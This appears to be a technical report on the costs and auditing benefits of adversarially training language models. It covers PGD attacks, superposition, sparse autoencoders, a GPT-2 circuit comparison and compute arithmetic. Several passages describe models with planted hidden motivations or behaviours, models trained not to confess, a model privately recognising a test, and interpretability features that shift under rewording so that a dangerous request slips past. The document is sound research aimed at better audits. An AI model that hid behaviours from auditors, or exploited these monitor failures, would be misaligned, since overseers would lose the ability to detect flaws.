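# What it would cost to adversarially train frontier AI models so that they are easier to audit

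## What is adversarial training, and why would it help someone inspect a model?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an attack program has altered to make the network fail. Researchers developed it, mostly for image classifiers, as a defence against people who might tamper with a system's inputs. The internals of networks trained this way are often easier for people to understand, so some researchers have proposed the method as an aid to auditing, which means examining a model to find out what it computes and whether it has hidden flaws. The proposal matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time. People most want to audit these models, but developers train them with the largest compute budgets, so multiplying the cost of training them would take a great deal of money.

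An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Training relies on the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. With the parameters held fixed, the same calculation shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this for a photograph of a panda. They moved each pixel value in the direction that raised the loss, by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person. An input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong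 is called an adversarial example.

Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If n inputs each move by ε in the direction that does the most harm, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. A photograph has so many pixels that the sum can change a lot even when each pixel changes very little.

### The objective and the attack

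Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two layers. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters, L for the loss and δ for the alteration. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average of L(θ, x, y) small. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

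where E is the average over the data and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the worst allowed alteration produces only a small loss, then every allowed alteration does.

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For example, a picture of a dog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attack takes seven steps of size 2 and may change each number by at most 8 in total.

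It starts by adding random noise within the budget. Suppose that one of the numbers is 120 in the original. It may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the noise happens to put it at 123. The program runs the noisy picture through the network, computes the loss against the correct label "dog", and then works backwards through the network to find the gradient for all 3,072 numbers. Where a higher value would raise the loss it adds 2, and where a higher value would lower the loss it subtracts 2. Say that the number goes up to 125. The program computes a fresh gradient for the new picture, and the second step takes the number to 127. The third would take it to 129, which is over the budget, so the program puts it back to 128. This return is the "projection" in the name. In symbols, each step is

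xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

with α for the step size and Π for the return to the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the one-step version, a single jump of size ε.

After the seventh step the picture still looks like a dog. The training program then uses it as an ordinary example labeled "dog" and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. When this photograph next comes up, the parameters have changed, and the attack begins again from a new random start. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which accounts for the extra compute.

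PGD seems to be a fair stand-in for the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found many different altered images with nearly the same loss, so gradient-based methods are unlikely to find a much worse alteration. Danskin's theorem also implies that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the parameters. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked inputs) of 45.8% against a 20-step attack. In this literature, robustness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a stated attack and budget.

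### The same idea for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they could change a pixel value from 120 to 122. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that tokenization blocks gradient attacks on the text itself. An attacker can still search over real strings of tokens. Fu and Wang (2026) explain in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that this is expensive because it requires either a hard discrete search or people and AI agents to rewrite prompts, and training constantly needs new attacks.

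Attacking one stage later avoids this problem. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything after that is continuous. PGD then works as it does on pixels, with a budget ε for the change to each token's embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024) reports that this takes orders of magnitude less compute than discrete attacks, and that the robustness can carry over to attacks made of real text. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation. For a simplified, linear transformer, they proved an upper bound on the error under attacks on the actual input, and this bound falls as the budget in embedding space grows.

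The attack can also go deeper. Latent adversarial training leaves the text unchanged and alters the activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the inner problem becomes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

and nothing else changes. For a sense of typical settings, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports 16 PGD steps with a bound of 6.0 on the size of δ, applied at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24, over 500 steps of fine-tuning. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes an attack on the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, a small open model.

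Some altered activations don't correspond to any text that a person could type. Casper and colleagues count this as a strength, because the method can then cover failures even when nobody has found an input that triggers them. Like nearly all this work on language models, theirs was meant to stop harmful outputs, not to make the model's internals easier to understand.

### What an auditor does with a model's internals

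Auditors can inspect a model from outside, by prompting it and reading its replies, or from inside, by reading its activations. Activations can reveal things that the replies leave out. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes training one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never said so in its output. In a separate exercise, auditors looked for a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, and found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool and in under 3% without it. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for independent confirmation before fully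 trusting them.

This kind of inspection has entered the routine of at least one frontier developer. Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an analysis of model internals among its checks on how far to trust the assessment. It is not always the best route, though. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and set an AI investigator to find them, and the investigator did best with tools that work from outside. (They also use the phrase "adversarial training" for something else, namely training a model not to confess under questioning. That made their models harder to audit, and it has no bearing on the method at issue.)

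A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "dog snout" or "text in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the layer's activation vector is the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. In large language models, neurons that represent only one feature seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

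One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In one of their toy networks, five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length one, a reading along one of them is about 0.31 when only a neighbouring feature is present, at full strength. This is called interference, and it does little harm to the network's performance as long as few features are present at once. But an auditor who takes a reading for one feature may be picking up a different one.

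A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the packing by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few active features from a very long list. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general prompts through the model under audit, used an SAE to list the 50 strongest features at each token, and reported the places where those features shared a theme. A *circuit* is the part of a model's computation that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Its *faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour it still reproduces when the rest of the model is disabled.

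### Why robustness might make a model readable

The first hint came from Goodfellow and colleagues, who remarked that adversarial training had left the weights of their digit classifier "more localized and interpretable". Five years later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a theory that would explain this.

They use "feature" more loosely, for any function f that turns an input x into a number, and they use labels y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed alteration δ, so that the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) within the budget is also above zero. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the label, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse that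 prediction. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn both kinds. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, because the attack changes them to favour the wrong label.

Two experiments support this. In the first, the researchers rebuilt each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images then produced a fairly robust classifier. In the second, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see dogs labelled "cat" in the new training set, yet a network trained on it did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. It could only have learned this from the pattern in the alterations, so that pattern must carry real information about cats.

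This complicates an auditor's work because an ordinary network may owe part of its accuracy to patterns that people cannot see. An explanation that mentions only snouts and whiskers would then be easy to understand but incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless someone addresses how the model is trained.

Researchers disagree about how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose. If so, robust training removes some things that a person could have recognised. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns should be called features, since a model ought to be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural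 features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. Superposition is another possible mechanism, and Elhage and colleagues report some evidence that it is associated with vulnerability to attack. None of this overturns the second experiment, but it does mean that saying robust training removes what people cannot see is a simplification.

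The proposal began with evidence from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, in which Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They looked at the layer just before the output. In one test, they picked a single number in that layer and adjusted images by gradient steps to make it as high as possible. The resulting images mostly looked meaningless for the ordinary network but showed recognisable things for the adversarially trained one, where the same number brought out the same concept from different starting images. Another test is more worrying for auditors who rely on activations. In the ordinary network, an almost invisible change to one photograph could make its internal representation nearly match that of a completely different photograph, so an auditor who saw only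 the activations would mistake one for the other. In the adversarially trained network, this failed until the change was much larger than the largest allowed in training.

Their explanation is that ε builds in a human prior. People do not react to tiny pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them too should encourage it to use the features that people use. This reasoning depends heavily on a small ε corresponding to changes that people overlook, as it does for pixels. Small changes to a language model's embeddings and activations have no such link to human perception, so the argument does not apply to text without further support.

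Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who led the latent adversarial training work above, drew on this finding in a 2023 series of essays to recommend adversarial training as a good way to get networks with readable internals. He argued that methods for making networks robust tend to make them interpretable, and vice versa. He was also pessimistic about relying on better tools to interpret ordinary networks. If those networks really do depend on useful patterns that people cannot recognise, he reasoned, no tool will give people an intuitive understanding of them, and it makes more sense to change the network. Casper conceded that Engstrom and colleagues had produced striking pictures but had not used them to get any practical engineering task done.

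The networks that need auditing are now mostly language models, far larger than ResNet-50. Adversarial training would multiply the compute needed to train them and probably make them somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. So it matters how much easier auditing would become in practice, how much adversarial training would cost in total for a frontier model, and whether any developer would pay for it mainly to help auditors.

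## How much easier to inspect are adversarially trained models?

The oldest evidence comes from the gradients of image classifiers. To see which pixels a decision depends on, an auditor can compute how the score for "dog" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and draw these gradients as a picture called a saliency map. For an ordinary network, the map often looks like static, with bright dots on the lawn as well as on the dog. For an adversarially trained, or robust, network, it more often follows the dog's outline. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) lists several studies that link robustness to more legible gradients and saliency maps, and one that attributed a robust network's decision to fewer parts of the input.

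Elimadi, an independent researcher, argues that these results leave open how hard a robust network is to reverse-engineer. The results describe how the output responds to the input, or how the activations are arranged. To learn how the network got from input to output, an auditor must trace the computation in between, which could be very complicated even when the saliency map is easy to read. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside robust networks. Most have asked whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and Elimadi has counted the parts of a small language model that carry out a particular task.

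### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

The interference that makes superposed activations hard to read also helps an attacker. For example, an attacker might be able to change five feature strengths by 0.1 in total, measured as the square root of the summed squares. If every feature had its own dimension, the attacker could raise the reading for one feature by at most 0.1, by changing only that feature. In the pentagon arrangement described earlier, a change of the same size can raise the reading by about 0.16 if the attacker raises the feature and its two neighbours and lowers the two features on the far side. Packing more features into the same space makes the gain larger.

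Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in their toy networks. They controlled how much superposition each network developed by varying how often features occurred, then compared its vulnerability to attack with that of a network without superposition. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension.

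For auditing, it matters more whether the reverse also holds, so that making a network robust reduces its superposition. Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained one set of networks normally and another on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, where an attack could change an input by up to 10% of its length. When features were equally rare, the robust networks stored fewer of them per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between two features was about twice as high in the ordinary network. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so something besides the amount of superposition must matter. Gorton and Lewis suspect it is the exact arrangement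 of the features.

Nobody knows all the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them directly and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They took ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained with perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and fitted SAEs to the activations after each of the network's four main stages. Each SAE could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time to rebuild an activation. At each limit, the SAEs rebuilt the more robust networks' activations with less error. Gorton and Lewis reason that a network with more superposition has more features active at once, so an SAE limited to a fixed number of features has to leave more of them out.

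They admit that SAE error is only a proxy, but they could not think of anything except reduced superposition that would lower it. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to compress even if the features overlapped just as much. Elimadi later found this kind of concentration in a robust language model. An auditor who relies on SAEs benefits under either explanation, because the SAE leaves less of the activation unexplained. But the ResNet18 result is stronger evidence for robust activations being easier to compress than for their features overlapping less.

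In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 SAE features on average, while images altered by PGD activated 351. This increase also fits the interference account, in which attacks work by nudging many unrelated features at once.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out the mechanism in more detail. For a toy classifier with a narrow middle layer, they derived the most damaging attack from the angles between the class directions. The attacks PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and a random direction scores about 0). When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

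They then trained real image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack meant to turn a truck into a car also moved the scores for horse and ship. The angles between class directions predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A network with several weaknesses could therefore become more robust by repairing one of the others, and an auditor would find that its features overlap as much as before. They did not study how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features, which they list as future work.

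### Which features disappear, and do they always?

If adversarial training does reduce superposition, it matters which features the network loses. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this with the same kind of toy network, 100 features squeezed into 20 dimensions, but fixed in advance which features were robust by multiplying the values of thirty randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other seventy by 0.2. The seventy weak features stood in for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. At all four levels of feature rarity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy weak features and kept the thirty strong ones. The ordinary network dropped nothing at the two highest levels of rarity.

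The result is very clean, partly because of the numbers chosen. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input length. At the highest level of rarity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value between 5.4 and 6. The average length is therefore roughly 9.5, and the attack can change an input by nearly 1. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by almost five times its largest possible value, and a network that tracked it would mostly be tracking the attack. Ignoring the faint features also adds almost nothing to the error on clean inputs.

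The experiment supports the idea that robust training leads a model to represent fewer features, which in turn reduces superposition. It does not show that the features a real network gives up are the ones people can't understand, because the toy features have no meaning to people. Some faint features might also interest an auditor. If a hidden flaw responded to a weak signal in the input, robust training might weaken that response without making the flaw easier to find.

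Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the chain sometimes runs backwards. They needed a way to count features in real networks, so they fitted an SAE to a layer and computed each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2, because the network hardly uses the other three. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a measure of superposition. On toy networks where Bereska and colleagues could check the answer, the method's results had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct values.

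The researchers trained image classifiers of various sizes against PGD attacks, on tasks with between two and ten classes. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network size. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while some late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gains disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

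Bereska and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the task relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features as extra defences, but one already at capacity loses some. The pattern is not perfectly regular. On three-class tasks, for instance, a moderate attack budget increased the number of features and a larger one reduced it, which they could not explain.

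This may also explain the apparent conflict with Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet18s classified photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, which is far harder than using CIFAR-10's ten, so the networks probably had little spare capacity. The two teams also used different measures. One measured an SAE's error and the other measured how evenly the SAE uses its features, and these don't necessarily change together.

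It is hard to say whether adversarial training would leave a frontier language model with more or fewer features to inspect. Such a model has enormous capacity, but predicting human text is an enormously demanding task that always leaves more to learn. Adversarial training should leave fewer features if the task strains the model's capacity, and might leave more if it doesn't. More features would not necessarily be worse for an auditor. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with a richer set of features that people can interpret, though they had no measure of interpretability to check this.

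### The GPT-2 experiment

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Elimadi's comparison of ordinary and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Elimadi first tried to train both versions from scratch, on 9.9 billion tokens, but the ordinary version barely learned the task that the comparison depended on. So both versions started from OpenAI's published parameters and trained on a further 1 billion tokens of web text, in the same order and with the same settings. Only the loss differed. The ordinary version minimised the usual error in predicting the next token. The robust versions minimised

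(1 − α) · L(clean) + α · L(attacked)

where L(attacked) is the loss after a ten-step PGD attack on the token embeddings, and α sets how much weight it gets. The perturbation budget was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of an embedding, and α was 0.2 or 0.5. That made six robust versions to compare with one ordinary version.

Comparing two models' internals on a task is only fair if both models can still do the task. Elimadi used a well-known test, indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Every version got between 99.4% and 99.6% of 1,000 such prompts right. The robust versions did worse on a second task, which involves comparing years, so the main conclusions are based on the first task.

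Elimadi also tested the robust versions against a stronger attack, because a model can learn to resist a weak attack while remaining open to a stronger one. To pass, a version's loss under a ten-step attack had to be within 0.10 of its loss under a one-step attack. Four of the six versions passed. The comparison focused mainly on the most robust of them, trained with the largest budget and an α of 0.5. The ten-step attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64, which divided the probability it assigned to the correct next token by about 5.2 on average. The same attack raised the robust model's loss by 0.36, which divided that probability by about 1.4.

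The first comparison used SAEs fitted to the activations that enter the eighth of the model's twelve blocks. Each SAE had 12,288 features for 768 dimensions and could use an average of 32 features per token. The mean squared error was 1.160 for the ordinary model and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. Elimadi trained three SAEs for each model from different random starting points, and the robust model's worst result was better than the ordinary model's best. The difference therefore seems to be real, at least for these two models, but it is small, and the improvement didn't grow steadily with robustness across the six versions. Elimadi also cites SAEBench, a benchmark on which lower SAE error did not reliably lead to better results in practical interpretability tasks.

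The second comparison found a larger difference. Elimadi ran the name prompts through both models and listed every SAE feature that became active at the three names or the last word. The ordinary model had 1,612 such features and the robust model had 1,196, or 26% fewer. The robust model used fewer different features over the whole set of prompts, but not necessarily fewer at any one moment, since both SAEs were allowed an average of 32 active features at a time.

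An auditor would start with the features that matter most to the answer rather than read all of them. Elimadi used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution, then ranked the features. Accounting for 90% of the total contribution took 343 features in the ordinary model and 276 in the robust one, about a fifth fewer. Accounting for half of it took 48 and 43, respectively. Most of the reduction is therefore in minor features, and an auditor who looked only at the leading ones would notice little difference.

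These differences held up fairly well. The robust model had fewer active features for all three SAE starting points, and the number fell further with larger budgets and greater weight on the attack. The robust model's activations were also more concentrated in a few directions, according to two measures that don't use an SAE. When Elimadi repeated the training on FineWeb, a different collection of web text, all of these measures moved in the same direction as before.

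### Why the size of a circuit depends on the faithfulness demanded

A short list of features is only a starting point for explaining how a model does a task. The explanation is a circuit, and Elimadi mainly asked whether the robust model's circuit for the name task is smaller.

GPT-2 Small can be drawn as a graph with 156 nodes: 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 layers of neurons, which process each token separately. The graph has 32,491 edges, each of which carries the output of one node to a later one. To find a circuit, Elimadi ran each prompt alongside a version with the two names swapped and estimated, for each edge, how much the answer would change if that edge carried its value from the swapped prompt. Elimadi then ranked the edges by this estimate, kept the top k at their original values, and gave the rest their values from the swapped prompt.

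To compute a circuit's faithfulness, let Y be the margin by which the model prefers the correct name. Then

F(k) = ( Y(circuit) − Y(swapped) ) / ( Y(original) − Y(swapped) )

Suppose the whole model scores the correct name 4 points above the wrong one on the original prompt, and 4 points below it when every edge carries its swapped value. A circuit that scores the correct name 3.2 points above the wrong one has recovered 7.2 of the 8 points between those two results, so its faithfulness is 90%. A circuit with 70% faithfulness still scores the correct name higher, by 1.6 points. Raising faithfulness from 70% to 100% therefore mostly changes how far the correct name scores above the wrong one.

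Elimadi measured faithfulness for a fixed series of circuit sizes, roughly doubling each time:

| Edges kept | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 32,491 (all) | 100% | 100% |

At 70%, the ordinary model is simpler, since its circuit takes 512 edges and the robust model's takes 1,000. At 85%, both take 1,000. At 90%, the robust model still takes 1,000 edges, while the ordinary model takes 4,000. At 95%, the robust model takes 2,000 and the ordinary model takes 16,000, which is about half of the entire graph and so hardly a simplification.

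The reason is that the ordinary model's curve climbs quickly to 87% and then almost flattens, gaining only four points as the circuit grows from 1,000 to 8,000 edges. The last part of the behaviour seems to depend on a very large number of weak connections in the ordinary model and fewer in the robust one, which matches what happened with the robust model's features. Elimadi doesn't establish why, but adversarial training may discourage a model from relying on many small contributions because an attacker could push them all in a harmful direction together.

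A flat curve also turns a small difference between the models into a large ratio. With 1,000 edges, the ordinary model reaches 87% and the robust model 91%. The ordinary model improves so slowly that it needs four times as many edges to gain the three points that would bring it to 90%. The factor of eight at 95% is even less reliable. The robust model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but drops back to 92% with 4,000, because adding edges in order of estimated importance sometimes makes a circuit worse. Elimadi counts the first size that reaches the target. If an auditor also required the circuit to stay above 95% at every larger size, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink to a factor of two.

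The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. All four versions that passed the robustness check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. In the FineWeb pair, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000. But changing the training text alone cut the ordinary model's count at 95% from 16,000 to 8,000. Elimadi trained only one ordinary model on each collection, measured circuits on a single set of 200 prompts, and did not estimate how much the counts would vary with other prompts or another training run.

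How useful this is to an auditor depends on the level of faithfulness the audit requires. For a rough idea of how a model does a task, 85% might be enough, and at that level the robust model has a tidier set of features but no smaller circuit. An auditor trying to rule out a hidden flaw has more reason to want higher faithfulness, because the flaw could be in the unexplained 15%. The robust model helps most at these higher levels, but its circuit for completing a simple sentence about two people still has between 500 and 2,000 edges, which is a lot for anyone to understand.

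### From tidier internals to better audits

None of these experiments measured whether auditors find hidden flaws more often or more quickly in robust models than in ordinary ones, so the size of the benefit a developer would be paying for has not been measured. Elimadi calls the GPT-2 work a first step towards testing whether robustness can improve auditing, and ends the toy-model paper by asking whether less superposition makes real models meaningfully easier to interpret.

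Such a test could borrow the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted behaviours in models. Researchers could plant the same flaws in an ordinary and a robust copy of a model and give both to the same auditors. Adversarial training after the planting might remove the flaws, which would be good for safety but would spoil the comparison. Planting the flaws afterwards, with ordinary training, might undo some of the robustness. The auditors also might not use the model's internals. An auditor that works best without them, like the AI investigator of Sheshadri and colleagues, might gain nothing from tidier features.

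Smaller circuits could make a suspicious behaviour easier to explain once someone has noticed it, but they would not help anyone notice it. To recover the circuit for the name task, Elimadi had to start with the task, a way to score it, and a matched set of prompts with the names swapped. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw has none of these. SAE features are more useful for the search itself, since an auditor can read through the active features without knowing in advance what to look for. But the features have to be dependable, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that they often aren't.

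In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each prompt 50 times, replacing a single word with a synonym, and compared the most active SAE features before and after. In three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, only about 66% to 73% of the features remained among the most active. An auditor using Sheshadri and colleagues' SAE tool could therefore get noticeably different lists of features for two sentences with the same meaning. An auditor who already knows which feature to watch is better off, because the synonyms did not switch on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues picked out.

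Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found larger changes. They reworded sentences to three degrees, from one synonym to a complete paraphrase, in five families of open models, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. Their measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For GPT-2's SAEs, it averaged 0.37 across layers after one synonym, meaning about 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 after a full paraphrase, or between 4 and 5 of the 20. Gemma 2 2B's features were much steadier, at 0.78 and 0.54. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about growing a culture concerned pathogens. After a small rewording, they concerned workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

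Adversarial training might help with this, depending on where the instability comes from. Ladner and Althoff attribute part of it to the language model. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the mildest rewordings, and they would expect steady features only from a robust model. When they retrained only the SAE to follow the model more closely under attack, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, but they could still guarantee that a rewording would preserve only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. This suggests that a better SAE is not enough and the model must become steadier too, which is an argument for robust training.

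Li and colleagues' evidence points more towards the SAE. Even after changes designed to scramble the SAE's features, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly could still detect the general subject of a prompt, such as whether it was harmful or concerned business. This information was still in the model, even though the SAE's description of it had changed. If the SAE is the main source of the problem, making the model robust would leave much of the problem in place. The two findings are compatible, since a model's representation of a sentence's broad topic can stay stable while its representation of the finer details changes. The obvious experiment is to reword prompts for Elimadi's two GPT-2 models and see which model's features change less. Elimadi did not run it, and tested robustness only against small changes to embeddings, which may not be a good substitute for rewording.

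SAEs have another weakness, unrelated to the input. Elimadi cites work in which two SAEs, trained on the same model and data from different random starting points, learned substantially different features. Elimadi uses three starting points, which guards against this when counting features, but an auditor still wouldn't know which of the three sets of features to believe.

The language-model evidence so far covers only how many features there are and how well they reconstruct the activations. It doesn't show whether people can understand the features, and the image results may be a poor guide to that. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews research on how efforts to make AI trustworthy in one respect can harm it in others. It reports that adversarial training often makes features easier for people to interpret in images, but that robust features in other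 kinds of data don't match the patterns people perceive as well. Adversarial training on those kinds of data can lead to behaviour that nobody can explain, and to explanations that reflect the model less accurately.

This is the same difficulty with small budgets that came up with Engstrom and colleagues, since people have no view about a 10% change in an embedding's length. The features that survive such training are those with a strong signal in the model's embedding space. They might be concepts such as "the name that appears twice" or unnamed statistical regularities of web text. Elimadi counted the robust model's features and ranked them by importance but did not test whether people could tell what they represent.

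## How much extra compute does adversarial training take?

Elimadi compared ordinary and robust versions of GPT-2 trained on the same billion tokens. Each robust version took between eight and nine times as much computation to train, and most of the extra computation went into generating the attacks. This multiplier comes from counting arithmetic operations, and model size cancels out of it, so it should be about the same for a frontier model trained with the same recipe.

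### Counting the operations

In a forward pass, a language model processes text to produce an output. For each token, it multiplies almost every parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2ND operations to process D tokens.

Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it does two calculations at every layer. It calculates how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, and passes that result to the layer below. It also calculates how the loss would change if the layer's weights changed, which the training program uses to update the weights. Each calculation takes about 2ND operations, as does the forward pass, so a full training step takes about 6ND.

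An attack step needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights, so it takes about 4ND, with 2ND for the forward pass and 2ND for the backward pass. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts to compare training methods.

After K attack steps, the program trains on the result. Some recipes train only on attacked inputs and others on clean inputs as well. If c is the number of losses the recipe trains on, this part costs 6ND for each of them. Dividing the total by the 6ND of an ordinary step gives the cost multiplier:

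M = (4K + 6c) / 6

Elimadi used ten attack steps and trained on both a clean and an attacked loss, so K = 10, c = 2 and M = 52/6, or about 8.7. Training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.4 × 10¹⁷. Each attack step adds two thirds of the compute of an ordinary training step, so the total depends mostly on the number of attack steps. The seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues, which trains only on attacked images, has an M of about 5.7.

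An implementation can easily use more compute than this, because standard training libraries compute gradients for every trainable parameter unless the programmer switches that off. With the default setting, each attack step computes a full set of weight gradients along with the input gradient. The weight gradients go unused and have no effect on the resulting model, but they raise the compute per attack step to 6ND. The formula becomes M = K + c, and the same recipe takes 12 times as much compute as ordinary training instead of 8.7.

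M is also higher for very long texts. When a model compares each token with earlier ones, it multiplies activations by other activations, not weights. The input gradient has to run back through both sets of activations, so this part of the work takes as much compute in an attack step as in a training step. As these comparisons take up more of the total compute, M rises from 8.7 towards 12.

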